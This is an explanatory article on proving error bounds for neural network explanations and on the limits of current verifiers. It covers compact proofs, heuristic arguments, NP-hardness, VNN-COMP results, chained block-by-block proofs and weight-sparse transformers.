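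This explanation makes a short error bound possible. After setting aside a linear part that they can handle exactly, Yip and colleagues show that the height of the curve changes by at most 2 per unit of angle, whatever a, b and c are. The error of each rectangle therefore depends only on its width and position. One pass over the neurons bounds the error for every input, without running all 3,481 pairs.

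For the network's four frequencies, the proved error bounds are between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, while the true errors are 3 to 5 per cent. The proof adds up the sizes of the errors from all the rectangles, but a region with too much area often lies next to one with too little, and the two partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this without a lot of computation.

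They treat any bound below 100 per cent as non-vacuous, which is a lenient standard, since a naive bound already gave 85 per cent when they repeated the analysis on other networks. Their own bound had a median of 40 per cent where the integral described the network well. It covers only the MLP's error, not the accuracy of the whole model. It also leaves out weaker frequencies that keep the network reliable for pairs where the main terms nearly vanish, so a bound can support an explanation that is still missing something important.

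In all these cases, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a sparse replacement network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. Each layer adds a new error and can amplify the errors from earlier layers, as in Andric's bound for replaced blocks.

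Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80 per cent with about 20 per cent more error.

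The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bound was informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Non-vacuous compact proofs of a whole model's accuracy have so far come from one-layer networks trained on small mathematical tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem.

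### Estimates that new arguments can revise

In slides from 2024, Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning the network, sampling, and heuristic arguments as possible remedies for compounding errors. Heuristic arguments come from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the original work on compact proofs. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

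A heuristic argument proceeds step by step like a proof but ends in an estimate. When nothing is known about how two quantities are related, the argument assumes they are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. If someone later shows that they are related, the estimate changes.

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons, each active on half the inputs when inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. Without further information, we would estimate that both are active on a quarter of the inputs. The estimate falls to zero once we learn that one neuron's input is the negative of the other's.

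In the network with 100 neurons per layer, a heuristic argument based on the assumption that the signs are unrelated would give a typical error of about 1 after three layers, instead of 1,000. This estimate stays useful in deep networks, where worst-case bounds tend to become vacuous.

Heuristic arguments could also help with rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is one in a billion, and a test on a million inputs would almost certainly miss it. A worst-case bound based only on the three individual rates shows only that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, because the conditions might always occur together.

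But if they always occur together, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of a million, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Giving up soundness means accepting this risk. The estimate also has no stated confidence level, so it isn't a statistical certificate. The risk is greatest when someone has deliberately hidden a pattern in the weights, since the estimate won't account for the pattern until somebody finds it.

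Deciding which arguments should count is also hard. Someone who points out only the correlations that raise an estimate can push it as high as they like without saying anything false. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good general method should have, found that no existing candidate had them all, and left finding such a method as their main open problem.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, tested a related approach in 2024 by estimating how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the models' internal values worked better than ordinary sampling. Searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output worked better still.

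### Do short, tight proofs measure understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that compact proofs both require and provide understanding, so a proof's length and tightness can measure how good an explanation is. To support this, they counted the values each proof leaves unexplained and must check by brute force: about a billion for the exhaustive proof, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, which the network does in the part they understood least. They knew that the head copies numbers, but not how it fits 64 of them into 32 dimensions.

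Across all 102 strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that these proofs also compress the network more, which nearly always loses something. It is therefore fairer to compare proofs of the same kind. In those comparisons, networks whose attention was closer to a single pattern got better bounds, as the theory predicts, but even in the clearest case this closeness accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in bounds between networks.

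A bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Moving an average from one term to another doubled the sub-cubic bound, although the explanation of how the network finds the largest number stayed the same. The improvement arguably reflects a fact about the network, since the step helps only because some parts of the network barely vary with one of their inputs, but the weaker proof would still have made the same explanation look half as good. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is weak evidence against it.

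Compounding errors raise a deeper problem for the measure. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why the noise in a network cancels out. If so, someone could understand everything worth understanding in a network and still have no short proof.

The choice of length as a measure is also open to question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because they test accuracy and simplicity together. (Jaburi also co-wrote the paper on rearrangements.) But they note that simplicity can mean the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it. They add that these measures may rank explanations differently. The number of operations in a proof measures how much work a computer must do, which may have little to do with how easily a person can follow the explanation.

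Finally, proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy, such as 95 per cent, does not show what the network does on the inputs it gets wrong. Explaining those errors would require a different theorem, such as one showing that the network and the explanation give the same wrong answers.

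## What stands in the way of guarantees for large models?

Most of the guarantees so far cover small image classifiers, one-layer transformers or single layers of language models. More computing power alone won't extend them to a whole language model, because bounds get looser with depth, it is hard to say which inputs a proof should cover, and the software that produces the proofs can be wrong.

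### Why exact verification is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and proved that the problem the verifier solves is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve an NP-hard problem in a manageable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a well-known NP-hard problem. It resembles the 2-SAT problem described earlier but has three variables or negated variables in each clause. Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "a or b or not c", add the penalty

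ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable x, add the penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network subtracts all the penalties from 1 and applies a final ReLU.

The network returns 1 on any assignment that makes every clause true. If no such assignment exists, it returns 0 on every input. This includes fractional inputs, because moving an input away from 0 or 1 lowers a clause's penalty by no more than it raises the variable's own penalty.

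The explanation "this network always returns 0" is therefore within δ = 0.5 of the network exactly when the formula has no solution. Anyone who could always check that explanation quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Even the shortest possible explanation can be hard to check, because the difficulty lies in the network.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It does this by making neurons switch on and off within the region where they were previously always on or always off.

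### Searching for the smallest circuit

Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even when checking each candidate is easy. Suppose the input names one item from a list, each hidden neuron is on for certain items, and the output is 1 if any neuron is on. If the neurons outside a circuit are set to zero, the circuit matches the network when every item turns on at least one neuron in the circuit. Finding the smallest such circuit is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, although testing a given circuit takes only one run per item.

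In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even in simple multilayer networks, and that many remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough.

Weaker goals require far fewer checks. Hadad and colleagues credit Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham with the idea of a quasi-minimal circuit, which needs only one indispensable component, and with the binary search used to find such a circuit. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. A binary search over them takes about 16 checks, while one greedy pass takes 36,864. Repeating the pass until no single neuron can be removed could take up to 680 million checks. But a quasi-minimal circuit may include almost the whole network, and each check over a region of inputs is a hard verification problem.

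### What verifiers can handle now

The best evidence on size comes from an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 problems in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again the next year, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent.

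The table shows some of the networks entered in both years. A tool may have solved only some of the problems for a given network.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
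| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

The number of parameters isn't the only limit, since GPT-2 small has 124 million, fewer than VGG-16. In some of the VGG-16 verification problems, only one pixel changes, and the image generators have only five inputs. The small vision transformers are a better guide to language models, but they have less than a thousandth of GPT-2's parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced the usual normalisation layers to make verification feasible.

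Verifiers can also run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. It timed out on 5 per cent of the questions overall, and on 14 per cent for one of the wider networks.

Sound but incomplete methods avoid the exponential computation but leave some true claims unproved. They are the realistic choice for a large model, but their bounds have to be tight enough to be useful.

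### How bounds grow through attention and depth

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies uncertain quantities together. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens that both carry the value 10, so the result is always 10. If an interval analysis records only that each token's share is between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives a range of 8 to 12, because it ignores the constraint that the shares add up to 1.

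The shares depend exponentially on the attention scores, so even moderate uncertainty about the scores can leave the shares nearly unknown. If the gap between two scores could be anywhere from −3 to 3, the first token's share could range from 5 to 95 per cent. Ladner and Althoff note that researchers can enclose attention layers, but often too loosely to support a useful claim about a replacement network.

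Depth makes this worse, because each layer's bound is computed over the previous layer's whole enclosure, including values that never occur. Small leftover terms that mostly cancel in practice can therefore dominate a worst-case bound.

Even for a single layer, a proved error bound can grow quickly with the size of the input region. For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6, Ladner and Althoff's median proved error rose from 11 when every coordinate could vary by 0.01 to about 51,000 when every coordinate could vary by 0.5. The second figure is rough because the search doubled the error bound until a proof succeeded, but the trend is clear. Retraining the autoencoder for verification reduced the median at 0.5 only to about 18,000.

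*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The paper also proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, it constructs a set of points at least 2 apart, so that balls of that radius around them never overlap. Interval analysis cannot prove that any network with one hidden layer classifies all these balls correctly. The number of points needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the radius.

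These theorems don't cover zonotopes, linear bounds or splitting. Splitting the two-neuron network's region at zero was enough to make intervals exact, but splitting every coordinate of GPT-2's activations once would produce 2⁷⁶⁸ cases. A verifier therefore has to choose a few useful splits, with no guarantee that they will be enough.

### Chaining proofs block by block

Ladner and Althoff propose to replace one enormous proof with a chain of smaller ones. Each block of the language model gets a box of possible input activations, and a verifier has to prove two claims about it:

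- Every output that the block can produce from its box lies inside the next block's box.
- The block's replacement network stays within a small δ throughout the box.

If an input lies in the first box, its activations lie in every later box, so all the error bounds apply to it. The verifier only has to handle one block at a time.

The first box must contain the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input words) of every allowed paraphrase. The researchers built the later boxes from activations they recorded while running paraphrases through the model, so these boxes are not guaranteed to be large enough. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small for the chain to hold.

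Enlarging a box is the simplest repair, but the next block then starts from a wider region and produces a wider output. If every block's proved output were 1.5 times as wide as its input, GPT-2's twelfth block would have an output about 130 times as wide as the first box. At those widths, the bounds on the replacement networks would probably be vacuous. The other remedies are to give the verifier more time, which may tighten the output, or to retrain the model's own blocks so that they amplify differences between inputs less. Ladner and Althoff expect to need a combination of these and haven't yet built the full chain.

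The chain also has to cover every token that the target word can attend to, whereas the existing proofs cover one position. It would compare each replacement with the original model's activations. Replacing all the blocks at once would make the errors feed into one another, which would require a further bound like Andric's.

### Which inputs should a proof cover?

A proof applies only to the region of inputs it covers, and the regions that are easy to verify rarely match the inputs people care about. Verifiers work best on boxes and balls, but sentences are isolated points in embedding space. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "big" and "large" usually doesn't correspond to any word.

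Ladner and Althoff build their starting region by taking the convex hull of each word's synonyms (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all) and combining these hulls across the sentence. With five options for each of ten words, the region covers about 9.8 million sentences without listing them. Many of those sentences are nonsense, because a synonym may fit a different sense of the word. The region also contains infinitely many points between the words.

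Real text occupies even less of the boxes at later layers. A box in 768 dimensions has about 10²³¹ corners, and a claim can fail at a corner far from the activations of any real sentence, so a counterexample in the box may not apply to real text. The boxes also exclude some real text, such as some longer sentences and translations.

One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, has both problems. It contains two small classifiers, one of which has to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The benchmark then draws a box around the results for many rewordings of the question, and the verifier must prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so the classifier may still miss a question worded in an unexpected way.

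Regions can also be realistic but tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. This is a more natural change than altering each pixel independently, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Some problems have better regions. Several benchmarks place an image generator in front of the classifier and vary a few of the generator's inputs, such as the distance to a car. Every point in the region then produces an image, though the proof's relevance depends on how realistic the generator is. When the inputs are a few physical quantities, a region can cover everything that matters. The competition's control benchmark requires a property to hold throughout a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Nobody has a comparable description of all the sentences a language model might receive.

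### Can we trust the verifier?

Even with a suitable region, the guarantee is reliable only if the program that reports success is correct. Rounding is one source of error. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips that add numbers in different orders can therefore give different outputs for the same network and input.

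In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect answers or missing counterexamples rose from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't offer sound proofs. Many verdicts therefore depended on differences too small to matter to most users.

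For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules so that a counterexample can count against another tool's proof only if it violates the claim exactly, on a fixed software setup. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but can't determine the exact answer.

Bugs in the verification tools are a separate problem. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or left out a counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Agate had 955 such results, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such mistakes. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a tool that reports a proof there is wrong.

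The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it in two months. The competition tested it on only a sample of problems, so this record doesn't prove that it is free of errors.

A safer approach is to make the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proving that a claim holds requires a record of every case the verifier considered. The verifier Marabou can produce this record as a tree, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and producing it uses a lot of memory and rules out some of the verifier's shortcuts.

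Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shortening these proofs by using a reduced network. One part of their proof shows that the claim holds for the reduced network, and the other shows that the reduced network's output always contains the original's.

The second part is easy to check because it repeats simple arithmetic. In their example, the method removes three neurons with values of 0, 0 and between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The checker only has to confirm that the reduced network includes that interval, and it can use exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. The researchers had not implemented or evaluated the method when they published it, so how much it shortens proofs is unknown.

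Proof assistants such as Lean can check the mathematics behind a verifier. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI tools to help formalise the Lean proofs for the steps they added to their verifier. Lean rejects any invalid step, so using AI doesn't make the proofs less reliable, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. The Lean proofs also don't cover the rest of the verifier or the MATLAB program that performs the calculations, and a bug in either could still produce a false bound.

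### Building models that are easier to verify

Developers could train models that are easier to explain and verify instead of improving verifiers. This can have drawbacks, as the table shows for image classifiers trained to resist small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the answer.

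| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Training for the larger region reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 26 percentage points. Widening the networks recovered a little accuracy but lowered the share that the verifier could certify, partly because more proofs timed out.

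The best-known attempt for language models is the weight-sparse transformer. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks were small enough to read. Such a model can be studied directly, without a replacement network like a sparse autoencoder, so there is no reconstruction error to bound.

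Sparse weights should also help verifiers. In the earlier example of a network with 100 neurons per layer and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the worst-case error grew tenfold at each layer. If each neuron instead had four incoming weights of 0.5 or −0.5, a typical error would stay the same size and the worst case would only double at each layer. After three layers, the bound would have grown by a factor of 8 instead of 1,000. This calculation assumes an idealised network, and attention would still multiply uncertain quantities together.

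Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser made their models less capable for a given size. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult, and the language models people use are far larger than that. A sparse model is also an explanation only of itself, so using one to explain an existing dense model would still require a proof that the two agree.

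Less drastic changes may have fewer drawbacks. For example, developers could use smoother activation functions in replacement networks, since JumpReLU and TopK both made autoencoders harder to enclose. This would leave the language model unchanged and tighten the bounds on each layer, but the model's own attention and MLP blocks would still widen the boxes in any chain of proofs.
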